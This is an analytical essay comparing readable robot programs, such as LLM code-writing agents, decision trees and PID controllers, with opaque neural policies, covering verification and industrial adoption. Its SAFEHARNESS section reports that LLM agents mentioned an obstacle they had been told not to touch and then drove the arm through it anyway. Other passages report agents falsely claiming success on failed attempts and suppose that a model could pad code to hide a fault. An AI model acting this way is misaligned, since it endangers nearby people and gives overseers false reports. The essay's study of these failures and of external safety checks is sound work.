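CaP-Agent0, a system by Fu and colleagues that writes a new program each time it observes the scene, matched or beat the human scripts on four of the seven tasks, although it had only small primitives. Its advantage was that it could detect a mistake and try something else, while the human script ran once from start to finish. In a separate test, a simulated humanoid had to pick up a radio. The human script often lost sight of the radio as the robot came close and succeeded in 36 per cent of 25 trials. The agent moved the robot to get a better view and succeeded in 56 per cent.

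Fu and colleagues also compared the agent with the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. They used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters standard kitchen tasks. In one version, objects swap places at the start. In the other, the instruction changes, so that the robot has to put the frying pan instead of the moka pot on the stove. The table gives success rates in per cent for three groups of tasks.

| Task group | Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
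|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | positions | 0 | 0 | 17 | 22 |
| Goal | positions | 0 | 0 | 38 | 26 |
| Spatial | positions | 0 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Object | instruction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Goal | instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Spatial | instruction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

Averaged over the three groups, π0.5 leads the agent by 5 points when positions change, which is a small positive tax. When instructions change, the agent leads by about 16 points, so its tax is clearly negative. The best score is only 38 per cent, so none of these policies would be of much use in a factory. The test also deliberately puts the VLAs in conditions they weren't trained for, so it can't show how the agent compares with them in conditions they were trained for.

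Berman and colleagues' results suggest that a vision-language-action model (VLA) outperforms language models on standard tasks. They paired language models with a VLA called MolmoAct on 40 standard LIBERO tasks. MolmoAct proposed each motion, and the language model accepted, edited or replaced it. Every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, but far better than the same language model controlling the arm alone, which succeeded in at most 5.5 per cent of trials. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, was a worse supervisor than some older models because it overruled MolmoAct too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, some pairs did succeed, but each pair had only 36 trials.

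*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, tests both a program written in advance and an agent in the loop. It uses five simulated tasks from RoboDojo, a robot benchmark with a public leaderboard. A language model wrote a set of tools, such as one that picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere. Two other models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then used those tools in both ways. For the program written in advance, the model inspected the scene, did dry runs and wrote the code, which then ran without the model's involvement. As an agent in the loop, the model chose a tool, saw the result and chose again.

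The programs succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes (24 per cent) and the agents in 28 of 50 (56 per cent). Both used the same tools and models, so the 32-point gap comes from being able to decide again after each step. The two models also succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes when they used no tools and directed the gripper one motion at a time. For these tasks, writing the whole plan in advance cancelled out the benefit of the better tools.

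The best learned policy on the leaderboard averaged 58.1 per cent on the same five tasks. At face value, the tax is 34 points for the program and 2 points for the agent. But the leaderboard has its own protocol, and the agents had only five episodes per task and model. If the episodes are treated as independent, 28 successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate between about 42 and 69 per cent, so the agent could easily be ahead of the learned policy or much further behind it. The difference between programs and agents is much better supported, since only the agent succeeded in 17 of the 50 matched pairs and only the program succeeded in one. The lead author and both corresponding authors work at Hexafuture, a company, and they developed the system that came out ahead.

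Ge and colleagues report from the leaderboard that learned policies keep a median of 12 to 16 per cent of their success when the layouts are randomized, while GPT-6 Astra, using RoboDojo's own tools, keeps 87 per cent. At those rates, a learned policy that starts at 58 per cent and keeps 14 per cent of that would fall to 8 per cent. Astra averaged 34 per cent on the five tasks with RoboDojo's tools and would fall to 30 per cent, so its 24-point deficit would become a 22-point lead. The real figures for these five tasks may differ, because the retention rates come from the whole benchmark.

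The choice of language model can matter more than any of these factors. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of language model and supporting software on the same 25 simulated two-arm tasks, using the same robot interface. None had the depth camera, object detector or grasp finder that other systems rely on. Success ranged from 2.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 73.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison included no neural policy, but a spread of 70 points means that any estimate of the tax for a code-writing robot depends on when it is made. CaP-Agent0's results come from models of late 2025.

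The code rarely caused the failures. Only 10 of the 2,167 programs that Astra submitted stopped with an error. In 280 of the 491 failed attempts across all nine combinations, Lyu and colleagues found no evidence that the arm had reached the right place. Judging positions from images was the harder part, and a robot would have to do that whether or not a person could read its plan.

### What a retry costs

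Retrying failed attempts can convert a gap in success rates into a gap in running time, much as Leike converted lost performance into extra computation. Suppose a program succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts and retries once after a failure. It then succeeds in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96 per cent of runs and makes 1.2 attempts on average, because one run in five needs a second attempt. If a neural policy succeeds 96 per cent of the time on its first attempt, and its attempts take as long as the program's, the program's tax is 20 per cent more running time.

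This holds only if the attempts are independent and the robot can both detect a failure and undo it. Without those assumptions, the formulas are

success with one retry = p + (1 − p)·d·q

average attempts = 1 + (1 − p)·d

where p is the success rate of the first attempt, d is the share of failures that the robot detects and can reverse, and q is the chance that a second attempt works when the first has failed. Independence means that q equals p.

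CodeActionBench gives some idea of realistic values, because each system attempted every task three times from the same starting scene. If Astra's attempts had been independent, at least one of two would have succeeded 93 per cent of the time. When two of its three actual attempts are picked at random, the figure is 83 per cent. Astra succeeded all three times on 15 tasks and never on three others, so a failure often meant that the task was too hard for it. After one failed attempt, another attempt succeeded only 35 per cent of the time.

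Failure detection was also imperfect. In its 20 failed attempts, Astra correctly reported failure 14 times, wrongly reported success three times and ran out of its allowance without a verdict three times. Claude Opus 5, in one of its two setups, wrongly reported success in 13 of 38 failed attempts. If we put Astra's figures into the formula (d = 0.7 and q = 0.35) and assume that every failure is reversible, a program that starts at 80 per cent reaches 85 per cent rather than 96.

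A real retry may do better than this, since these attempts began from scratch and a robot could learn from what went wrong. Berman and colleagues found that newer models gain more from repeated attempts than from better first ones. Whether a failure can be undone depends on the task, as CaP-Agent0 could find a new grasp after knocking over a drinks can, but no policy can put spilled liquid back in the jug. The 20 per cent tax applies to reaching a fixed target of 96 per cent. The neural policy can retry as well, so a buyer who wants the highest possible success rate would still see a gap.

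### Demonstrations, labour and model calls

Success rates don't measure the work needed to produce each kind of policy. A VLA needs demonstrations, and OpenVLA's developers trained it on 970,000 recorded movements of real robots. If each took one minute, that would be about 16,000 hours of recording. The developer does this work once and many users can benefit, but a new robot or a new kind of task may need further recordings.

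A script written by a person needs no demonstrations and costs very little to run. But an expert has to write one for each task, and Fu and colleagues describe this work as slow and the scripts as hard to reuse. Their 88.5 per cent therefore comes from a kind of policy that few small factories could afford for a job that changes every week.

A language model replaces the expert's labour with a charge for every use. In CodeActionBench, an attempt by Astra cost about 3 dollars and took eight minutes, during which the arm moved for about 33 simulated seconds. Including failed attempts, each completed task cost 4.60 dollars with Astra, 3.50 with the much weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash and 72 with Claude Sonnet 5. At Astra's rate, completing a thousand tasks a day would cost 4,600 dollars daily.

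Reusing a saved program avoids most of that. When Ge and colleagues had Astra put a block into a bowl with a real robot arm, the first trial took 71 seconds and used 731 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The next two trials reused the script from the first, taking 52 and 61 seconds and using 182 and 417 tokens. The savings depend on the job staying the same. Ge and colleagues also did not measure the resources used to write their tools, including seven revisions of one tool under an author's direction, so the total resources their system required are unknown.

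The best choice for a buyer depends largely on how often the job changes. If a line makes the same part for years, the expert's time or the model's fee adds little to the cost of each part, and a finished program may be the cheapest policy. If the job changes daily, nobody has time to write a script or record demonstrations, and a few dollars in model fees may be acceptable. The neural policy is most attractive between these cases, when the tasks resemble those in its training data and come up often enough to justify collecting more data.

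### The tax by type of task

RoboDojo's five tasks show that an average can be very misleading. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first two columns combine results from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with ten episodes per task, so each episode accounts for ten percentage points. The third column shows results for the learned policy with the highest average on the leaderboard, under the leaderboard's protocol.

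| Task | Program written in advance | Model deciding after each call | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 20 | 40 | 57 |
| Pour balls into a vase | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Fold clothes | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Swap blocks | 10 | 90 | 39 |
| Stack blocks | 50 | 70 | 69 |

The agent's tax runs from 60 points for folding clothes to minus 51 for swapping blocks. Cloth changes shape whenever the gripper touches it, so a plan made of "pick up here, put down there" captures little of what matters. Most of the agent's failures came from choosing a bad place to pinch the fabric. A person who chose the points and used the same tool folded the clothes in four of five episodes, so choosing better points would remove much of this tax. Blocks keep their shape, and the hard part of swapping them is doing the steps in the right order, which is easy to express in code.

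The primitives also account for some of the difference. The agent is clearly ahead only in swapping blocks and pouring balls. For swapping blocks, its tools included a procedure for placing a block on a pad. For pouring balls, Ge and colleagues added a special pouring tool after the general one had done poorly. In both cases, someone had built knowledge of the task into the tools beforehand. That is a legitimate way to build a robot, but it should be counted as part of the work that the readable design requires.

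On current evidence, the tax is close to zero for simple control problems with few inputs. It is small or negative for an agent that moves rigid objects, especially when layouts or instructions change, and large for handling cloth and balancing on two legs. Driving fast on a known track falls in between. Premise 1 is therefore false for many robot-arm jobs, if an agent in the loop counts as readable. But the program written in advance, which an engineer could have checked before the robot moved, did worse than the learned policy on all five tasks, by 5 to 80 points.

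## Whether a readable robot program is a safer one

The performance lost by using a readable program counts as an alignment tax only if readability makes the robot safer. It is hard to tell whether it does without separating four properties that are easy to confuse.

A policy is readable if a person can work out from its text what it will do. It is provable if a software tool can establish that some statement about it, such as "the gripper never goes below the table", is true in every situation the tool considers. It is safe if it doesn't cause harm when people use it. It is aligned if it pursues what its users want, rather than something that looks the same most of the time.

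A policy can have any of these properties without the others. The cube-stacking program that never closed its gripper was readable but didn't do what its users wanted. A neural policy that nobody can read may work for years without hurting anyone. An arm that provably stays above the table can still hit a person's hand in that space. Readability can contribute to safety if a person finds and removes a dangerous step, or if the program is simple enough to make a proof practical.

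### How to prove something about a small tree

Testing is a slow way to establish that failures are rare, whereas a proof can cover every starting position at once. To be 95 per cent confident that a policy fails in less than a fraction f of its runs, an engineer needs about 3/f runs without a failure. Showing that a robot hits a worker's hand in fewer than one run in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 runs without a hit.

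*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) showed how this can work for decision trees. Its method, VIPER, trains a neural network on a task and then trains a tree to copy it. In each round, the current tree performs the task, the network labels every situation with the action the network would have taken, and VIPER fits a new tree to all the examples so far. Situations where a wrong action would do more harm get more weight, which keeps the tree small.

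One of their tasks was a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box 30 units wide and 20 high and the player slides a paddle along the bottom. The network played perfectly, and so did the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree never loses. The ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half and hits the paddle should return to the upper half within 40 steps. If the ball returns from every possible start in the upper half, the same argument applies again after each return, so the tree never loses.

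The ball's motion and the tree are both piecewise linear. Once the outcome of each test in the tree is fixed, along with whether the ball hits a wall, the next position is a linear function of the current one. Bastani and colleagues wrote the 40 steps as linear inequalities, added the condition that the ball does not come back, and used the general-purpose solver Z3 to search for numbers that satisfy all of them. If no such numbers exist, the tree never loses.

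The Z3 solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor move and added one test at the top of the tree to override it. Widening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also fixed the problem. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The original network did not have this fault, so copying it into a tree had made the policy less safe until the repair. But the researchers could not tell whether the network had other faults.

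The proof applies to a frictionless box with known equations. Bastani and colleagues couldn't prove that their tree for the real Atari game never loses, because they had no equations for the game. They proved that a pole balanced on a moving cart stays up, but only for the first ten time steps and with simplified equations. A robot arm reaching into a bin of loose parts would be much harder to describe in equations.

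### Why large networks are harder

Many neural networks are also made of linear pieces, but they have far more of them. A common type of unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network with n such units can have up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10^15 for 50 units, while the 31-node tree has 16 possible outcomes per decision. Solvers can rule out many combinations without trying them, but the work still tends to grow very quickly with the size of the network.

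Bastani and colleagues compared a decision tree and a neural network on a simpler question, how far the seven numbers describing an Atari Pong position can change before the policy picks a different move. Computing this for a 769-node tree took just under three seconds per position. For a network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

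*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* points out that different software checked the trees and the networks, so the times partly reflect the tools. Its own test covers only networks. It used 500 random questions per task about whether a policy would ever take a certain action in a certain range of situations, such as whether a lunar lander close to the ground would ever push itself downwards. Checking time rose roughly exponentially as the networks became larger and slower to run, although all of them were tiny compared with a VLA. This supports the claim that proofs take longer for larger policies, but it doesn't show that a tree is faster to check than a network of the same size. The paper also notes that nobody knows how to choose questions that cover every risk.

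### Measuring readability

Readability is hard to define. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions the common assertions that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. The 2016 version distinguishes between understanding a whole model, its individual parts and the algorithm that trained it. A linear formula with thousands of inputs is too long to understand as a whole, and its individual weights mean little if each input is itself a complicated calculation. According to an online summary, Lipton also points out that humans are not transparent in any of these ways. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept".

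Asking people is the obvious way to find out whether they can read a policy, but researchers have rarely done it. In *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis had 33 people read programs for Karel, a simulated robot on a grid, and 60 people read programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game. The participants rated each program from 1 to 5 and then picked the video that showed its behaviour. Karel's stair-climbing program scored 4.3, and 75 per cent of readers picked the right video. For another Karel program, the figures were 3.1 and 31 per cent. The two original MicroRTS programs scored 3.9, yet only 56 and 59 per cent of readers picked the right video. Although programs of this kind had a reputation for being interpretable, about two in five readers were wrong about what these two did, which matters more for safety than the rating.

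User studies are expensive, so researchers also use proxy measures of readability, which can give conflicting results. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trees looked more readable than networks when judged by the time needed to compute an action, because each decision uses only one path through the tree. Some small networks looked more readable than trees when judged by the size of the whole policy.

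Bashir and colleagues propose the LINT score, which uses the language model GPT-4 in three roles. An explainer describes in ordinary language what a program does, a verifier checks that the description contains no line-by-line programming instructions, and a reconstructor writes a new program from the description alone. One version of the score is the share of situations in which the original and reconstructed programs choose the same action. Padding the programs with useless code lowered this score from 0.72 to 0.58 in MicroRTS and from 0.33 to 0.09 in Karel.

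The LINT score correlated moderately with readers' ratings in Karel (0.45) and weakly in MicroRTS (0.28). Its correlation with their choice of video was weaker, at 0.20 in Karel and 0.13 in MicroRTS. It still did better than counting lines of code or asking GPT-4 for a rating directly. LINT can separate a very clear program from a very unclear one, but it is a poor basis for concluding that an engineer will notice a fault.

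In a user study quoted in the forum post *operationalizing interpretability*, transparent models made people worse at correcting inaccurate predictions, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them. An opaque policy can still offer some useful signals. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues studied a small network that controlled a simulated running robot. One of its neurons was most active when the robot was at risk of losing its stride, such as when it was tipping forward. An engineer could use that neuron as an alarm without understanding the rest of the network.

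### A safety test for robots that write code

The success rates in the robot comparisons show how often a robot finished its task, but not whether it hit anything on the way. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a September study of coding agents, measured both. It ran 32 simulated tasks ten times each. Every task included an obstacle, such as a wine bottle or a mug, that the robot must not touch. An episode counted as unsafe if the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre. The table gives results in per cent, and the study reports the last column only for the coding agents.

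| Policy | Task done | Obstacle unmoved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | 57.8 | 17.1 | – |
| π0.5 with a safety layer | 67.5 | 68.9 | – |
| GPT-5.5 agent | 56.2 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.5 agent with harness | 78.8 | 86.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra agent | 50.0 | 34.4 | 18.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra agent with harness | 81.2 | 91.9 | 78.1 |

Without the harness, the Astra agent moved the obstacle in 66 per cent of episodes and the GPT-5.5 agent in 56 per cent. Most of Astra's successes were also unsafe. The instructions forbade touching the obstacle, and the agents mentioned it in their reasoning, but they often sent the arm straight through it anyway. This was partly because they drew on stored skills that had worked in scenes without obstacles. Without those skills or a VLA to call, Astra left the obstacle alone in 62.5 per cent of episodes. With both, it completed more tasks but knocked into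 more things.

The harness is a set of checks around the agent. A segmentation network draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the agent proposes a route as a series of points. Code outside the language model rejects the route if the gripper, or whatever it is holding, would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it, and the agent must then propose another. The same check runs while the arm moves. If the obstacle is right beside the target, the gripper approaches from the far side. Each used alone, the route check raised the share of episodes in which the obstacle was not moved from 34 to 80 per cent for Astra, and the approach rule raised it to 49 per cent.

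The agents' code was readable with and without the harness, so readability alone did not make them safe. With a safety layer that edits its motions, the unreadable VLA hit the obstacle far less often than the agents without the harness. But an explicit route did help, because the checking code could reject it before the arm moved and prompt for a better one, whereas the VLA's safety layer can only alter a motion the VLA has already generated. That may be why the harness did better, although the systems also differ in other ways.

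Task success rose along with safety, so the harness had a negative alignment tax on these tasks. Xu and colleagues were testing their own system, and each simulated scene had only one obstacle. On a real arm with two obstacles, over 40 trials, the harness raised the share of GPT-5.5's trials without a collision from 45 to 82.5 per cent, which still leaves a collision in roughly one trial in six, far too many for a robot working beside people.

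### Four hard cases

A tree can be too large to read. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a simulated running robot scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of 4 per cent, but it had 9,757 nodes. A person could trace one decision through it but couldn't grasp the whole. It may still be possible to prove properties of trees this large. On Atari Pong, another method's tree with 7,967 nodes took 36 to 40 seconds per position to check, compared with three seconds for VIPER's tree with 769. VIPER needed those 769 nodes for the perfect score of 21 but only 127 for a score of 20. A developer who gives up the last point gets a tree that is easier to read. But a verification tool can already handle the larger tree, so the smaller one improves safety only if a reader finds something the tool wasn't set up to check.

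Clear code can also depend on an opaque object detector. The harness's route check is simple geometry, but a neural network draws the boxes around obstacles. If a box is off by 20 centimetres, the code may approve a route that goes through the real obstacle. A proof about the code would hold only if the box were right. If the detector missed the obstacle in one scene in 200, no proof about the code alone could guarantee fewer than one collision in 200 runs. An engineer can still read the code to see which component to test and how much error the safety margin allows for.

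A readable program can still be trained for the wrong goal. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to keep a pole on a cart from falling, then extracted a decision tree that got a perfect score. When they tried to prove that the pole would settle upright, they found that it wouldn't, because the score had only required the pole to stay above a certain height. The original network had the same defect. To fix it, they had to train a new tree on a different teacher designed for stability. A proof that the pole stayed above the required height would not have revealed the defect. Someone reading the tree might have noticed it, but only if they knew that users wanted the pole to settle.

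The remaining case is clear code from a model that nobody can inspect. If the program is short and complete before the robot starts, its origin matters little, since a reader or a solver can examine it. VIPER's repaired Pong tree, for example, was copied from a neural network. Longer programs are riskier. In Bashir and colleagues' study, useless extra code made programs harder to read, and a model trying to hide a fault could add such code, though the study did not test that. An agent that writes programs while the robot runs is harder still to check, because its next program doesn't exist yet. Reading the agent's stated reasoning would not have been enough in Xu and colleagues' tests, where agents acknowledged the obstacle and hit it anyway. The harness worked because it checked each route without relying on the agent's intentions.

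### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that always matched the opaque model would make that model unnecessary. One that matches it 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user may not know when.

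Rudin also disputes that a readable model has to be less accurate. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 pieces of information. In data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as three rules based on age, sex and previous offences. Short rules are also safer, even if nobody reads them, because they need fewer entries and so give clerks fewer chances to make a mistake. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

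The algorithm that found the three rules minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy a developer would give up to have one rule fewer. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point. The formula puts an explicit price on readability, and in the Florida data the best three-rule model cost nothing compared with COMPAS.

This evidence applies only partly to robots. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its maker keeps it secret, whereas nobody can follow the weights of a VLA. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, which resemble the joint angles and speeds in simple control problems. Rudin acknowledges that deep networks have brought major gains for images and that interpretability is harder to define there. Interpretable models can also take more computation and expertise to build.

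Rudin argues that opaque models persist partly because they are easier to profit from. A company can charge for every COMPAS prediction, but it has no obvious way to make money from three rules that anyone can copy. A readable model could therefore lose to competitors even if it performs just as well. Rudin thinks only policy can fix this, and suggests barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Robot makers are less exposed to the problem because customers who can read the program still have to buy the robot.

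## Niches where readable controllers kept their buyers

Simple, readable controllers still run most factories and process plants, decades after engineers developed more complex alternatives. Either readable designs can survive competition, or they haven't faced much of it. A niche is a group of buyers who choose the readable design even when an opaque rival is on sale, because their needs justify its worse performance or higher price. In a market with no opaque rival, everyone buys the readable design, but we can't tell what they would buy if they had a choice. We can distinguish these situations with the three tests for a historical case: the readable design was worse or cost more, an opaque rival was on sale, and buyers were free to switch.

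### Factory logic and taught robots

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that controls a machine. It reads the sensors, runs its program, sets the motors and valves, and starts again, usually many times a second. One PLC can handle several hundred devices or control loops, according to *Industrial Process Control Systems*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Typical uses include robotics, packaging lines, and starting and stopping motors.

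Most PLC programs use languages from an international standard, IEC 61131-3. One of these languages, the ladder diagram, imitates the wiring drawings that electricians used before PLCs existed. A line of the diagram for a conveyor might run the motor if the start button is on, the guard is closed and the bin isn't full. If the conveyor won't start, a technician can open that line on a laptop, see that the "guard closed" signal is off, and check the guard.

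Faults in PLC logic that handles three on/off signals are quick to find, and the factory loses no performance by using it. Engineers already know the right response to those signals, so a neural network could at best reproduce it. This kind of logic therefore has no tax, so it fails the first test.

Operators usually teach an industrial robot its program by moving the arm to each position with a handheld control and saving the position. The robot then repeats the sequence. If the parts always arrive in the same place, the arm can return to each point within a fraction of a millimetre, thousands of times a day. The learned policies on the RoboDojo leaderboard were far less reliable, though on harder tasks. A factory that positions its parts accurately has little use for a policy that can cope with disorder, and taught programs probably have no tax on such jobs either.

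Few factories have had to choose between readable and opaque controllers, because opaque ones are only beginning to enter most of the factory robot market. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the total in operation to 5 million. These figures don't separate taught robots from learned ones, but sales of humanoids, which often rely on learned policies, give a rough indication. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian report on the federation's figures, puts the number of humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025 at only about 7,000. Many buyers wanted them to generate training data, and carmakers testing them typically had fewer than ten.

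### PID loops in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants are a better test, because more complex controllers have been on sale there for decades. To hold a temperature, pressure or level steady, these plants mostly use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers. The output of a PID controller is

u = K·(e + (1/T_i)·∫e dt + T_d·de/dt)

where e is the gap between the target and the measurement, and K, T_i and T_d are settings that plant staff can adjust. The three terms respond to the present gap, the accumulated gap and the speed at which the gap is changing.

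Suppose a tank has been below its target temperature for five minutes, and the gap has closed steadily from 4 degrees to 2. The gain K is 2 percentage points of valve opening per degree, the integral time T_i is five minutes and the derivative time T_d is one minute. The present gap adds 4 points, the accumulated gap adds 6, and the closing rate of 0.4 degrees a minute subtracts 0.8. The controller therefore opens the steam valve by 9.2 points, and anyone who knows the settings can check the sum by hand.

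Hägglund and Guzmán state in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world* (2024) that PID accounts for more than 90 per cent of industrial control, but they do not measure the share. Åström and Hägglund (2019) make an "educated guess" that billions of control loops are installed worldwide each year, many of them in phones and cars.

PID gives up some performance. Hägglund and Guzmán describe a 2018 study in which Soltesz and Cervin compared it with linear controllers of any complexity on 124 model processes. After a sudden disturbance, the more complex controller never reduced the accumulated error by more than 50 per cent. Hägglund and Guzmán, both advocates of PID, take this as a sign that PID is close to optimal. But a reduction near 50 per cent would matter to a plant where small errors spoil the product, so PID may well pass the first test on some processes. The other controllers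 in the study were formulas, not neural networks, so it measured the performance lost to simplicity rather than to readability.

Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s expected adaptive controllers, which change their own settings as they run, to replace PID. In the 1990s they had similar hopes for fuzzy controllers, which follow loosely worded rules. Hägglund and Guzmán report that both are now rare in industry. Model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the process to plan several moves ahead, has done much better. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes it as a standard in various industries since the 1980s. But MPC often sets the targets for PID loops, so plants could add the more complex controller without giving up the simpler one.

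A learned rival to readable controllers has also reached the market. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials would formally adopt its controller, trained by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error), for a distillation column. Yokogawa called the adoption a world first. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, gives the results. In early 2022 the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control, and it has now been in routine use for more than four years.

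Before ENEOS used Yokogawa's learned controller, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The controller didn't replace a working PID loop, so its results don't show that it outperforms PID. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said that the company deliberately avoided replacing PID where it worked well. Yokogawa has also installed learned controllers at a Saudi gas plant. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports far fewer manual interventions there, and preliminary savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the liquid that removes acid gases, but it gives no direct comparison with PID.

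PID therefore only partly passes the second test. Opaque controllers are on sale, but the best-documented one took over a job that people were doing. A stricter test may be starting, because Yokogawa planned to start selling a version of its main control system with built-in AI functions on 19 November 2026, according to its Japanese-language press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). If buyers get both kinds of controller in the same product, trying the learned one on an existing PID loop should become much easier.

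On the third test, the ENEOS case shows that at least some plants are free to adopt a learned controller. Airlines have less choice. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, partly attribute the survival of PID in airliners to certification requirements. They also note that process plants can operate for decades and that new equipment has to work with existing equipment. These conditions protect PID for reasons unrelated to its readability.

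### Do buyers want transparency or simplicity?

The failure of fuzzy controllers suggests that readability alone isn't enough, and that it wasn't what buyers mainly wanted. A beginner can understand a typical fuzzy rule, such as "if the tank is slightly cold, open the valve a little", more easily than the PID formula. But someone has to define "slightly cold" for every rule, which can be more work than adjusting a PID controller's three settings.

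Plant operators also tolerate a good deal of opacity around their PID loops. Hägglund and Guzmán explain that engineers link the loops into larger structures, often through ad hoc solutions developed over many years. Engineers commonly copy these structures from old plants to new ones, and many are unpublished. Control system suppliers often provide little documentation for their PID software and don't let customers edit it. A person can therefore check one loop by hand without understanding how the whole plant will respond.

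Engineers give mostly practical reasons for using PID. The IEEE Control Systems Society says that it works reasonably well, generally needs no model of the process and is relatively easy to tune. Hägglund and Guzmán add that plant staff can retune it or switch it to manual themselves, whereas other controllers often require outside consultants. In a survey by Samad and colleagues, the 31 respondents from the process industry ranked cost reduction first among reasons for further improvements, then quality, then availability and reliability, which left performance outside the top three. The industry will pay for better control if it saves money or improves the product, but not for a smaller error alone.

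van Niekerk, le Roux and Craig, in *Artificial intelligence based learning methods for the automatic tuning* (2026), give readability a larger role. They attribute PID's popularity to its simplicity and to settings whose effects people can interpret, and they note that neural controllers are often hard to troubleshoot during a fault. The value of easier troubleshooting depends on how often the controller fails. A readable controller produces more over a year if

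n·d > g·H

where n is the number of faults a year, d is the extra hours needed to fix an opaque controller, g is the fraction by which the opaque controller raises output, and H is the hours that the line runs in a year.

Suppose a line runs for 6,000 hours a year and the opaque controller raises output by 0.5 per cent, which is worth 30 hours of production. If a technician can fix the readable controller two hours sooner after each fault, it saves 40 hours in a year with 20 faults and is the better choice. With 10 faults it saves only 20 hours, and the opaque controller is better. These numbers are illustrative and assume that both controllers fail equally often. The value of an hour's production doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both the extra output and the time saved. Expensive downtime is therefore a reason to prefer the readable controller only if the opaque one's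 advantage is something other than higher output, such as lower steam use.

Plants seem to keep PID because it is simple enough for their own staff to adjust and repair. Readability helps, but it is largely a by-product of that simplicity. This niche can protect readable controllers only while opaque ones remain harder to maintain. Simplicity also does not guarantee that staff use the controllers well. Van Niekerk and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which up to 66 per cent of control loops performed below their potential, and operators ran about a third of loops in manual mode.

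### Proved software on the Paris metro

Buyers of railway signalling, by contrast, want proof that the software is safe, which takes much more work than making it easy to repair. For line 14 of the Paris metro, a driverless line that opened in 1998, the supplier Matra Transport wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using this method start with a mathematical statement of what the software must guarantee, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then refine that statement into code in small steps. Each step generates theorems and is valid only once a proof tool or a person has proved them all.

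Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, gives figures for line 14 and for a later shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport in *Formal Methods: Theory Becoming Practice* (2007).

| | Line 14 | Airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of final code | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Theorems to prove | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Theorems that needed a person | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Labour for those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

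Labour per 10,000 lines of code fell by about two thirds, from 0.83 to 0.29 person-months. This supports the objection, made against premise 4 of the competition argument, that the cost of a safer design may not last.

In return, the developers could do without unit tests, which check each small part of a program separately. The 7.1 person-months come to about 150 working days. Testing 86,000 lines in that time would mean covering roughly 580 lines a day, which is probably too many to test safety-critical code thoroughly. The proofs may therefore have taken less work than the tests they replaced. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre, 2007) reports that nobody found a bug in the line 14 software after the proofs, in later testing or service. Its authors worked for a company that sells B tools and services.

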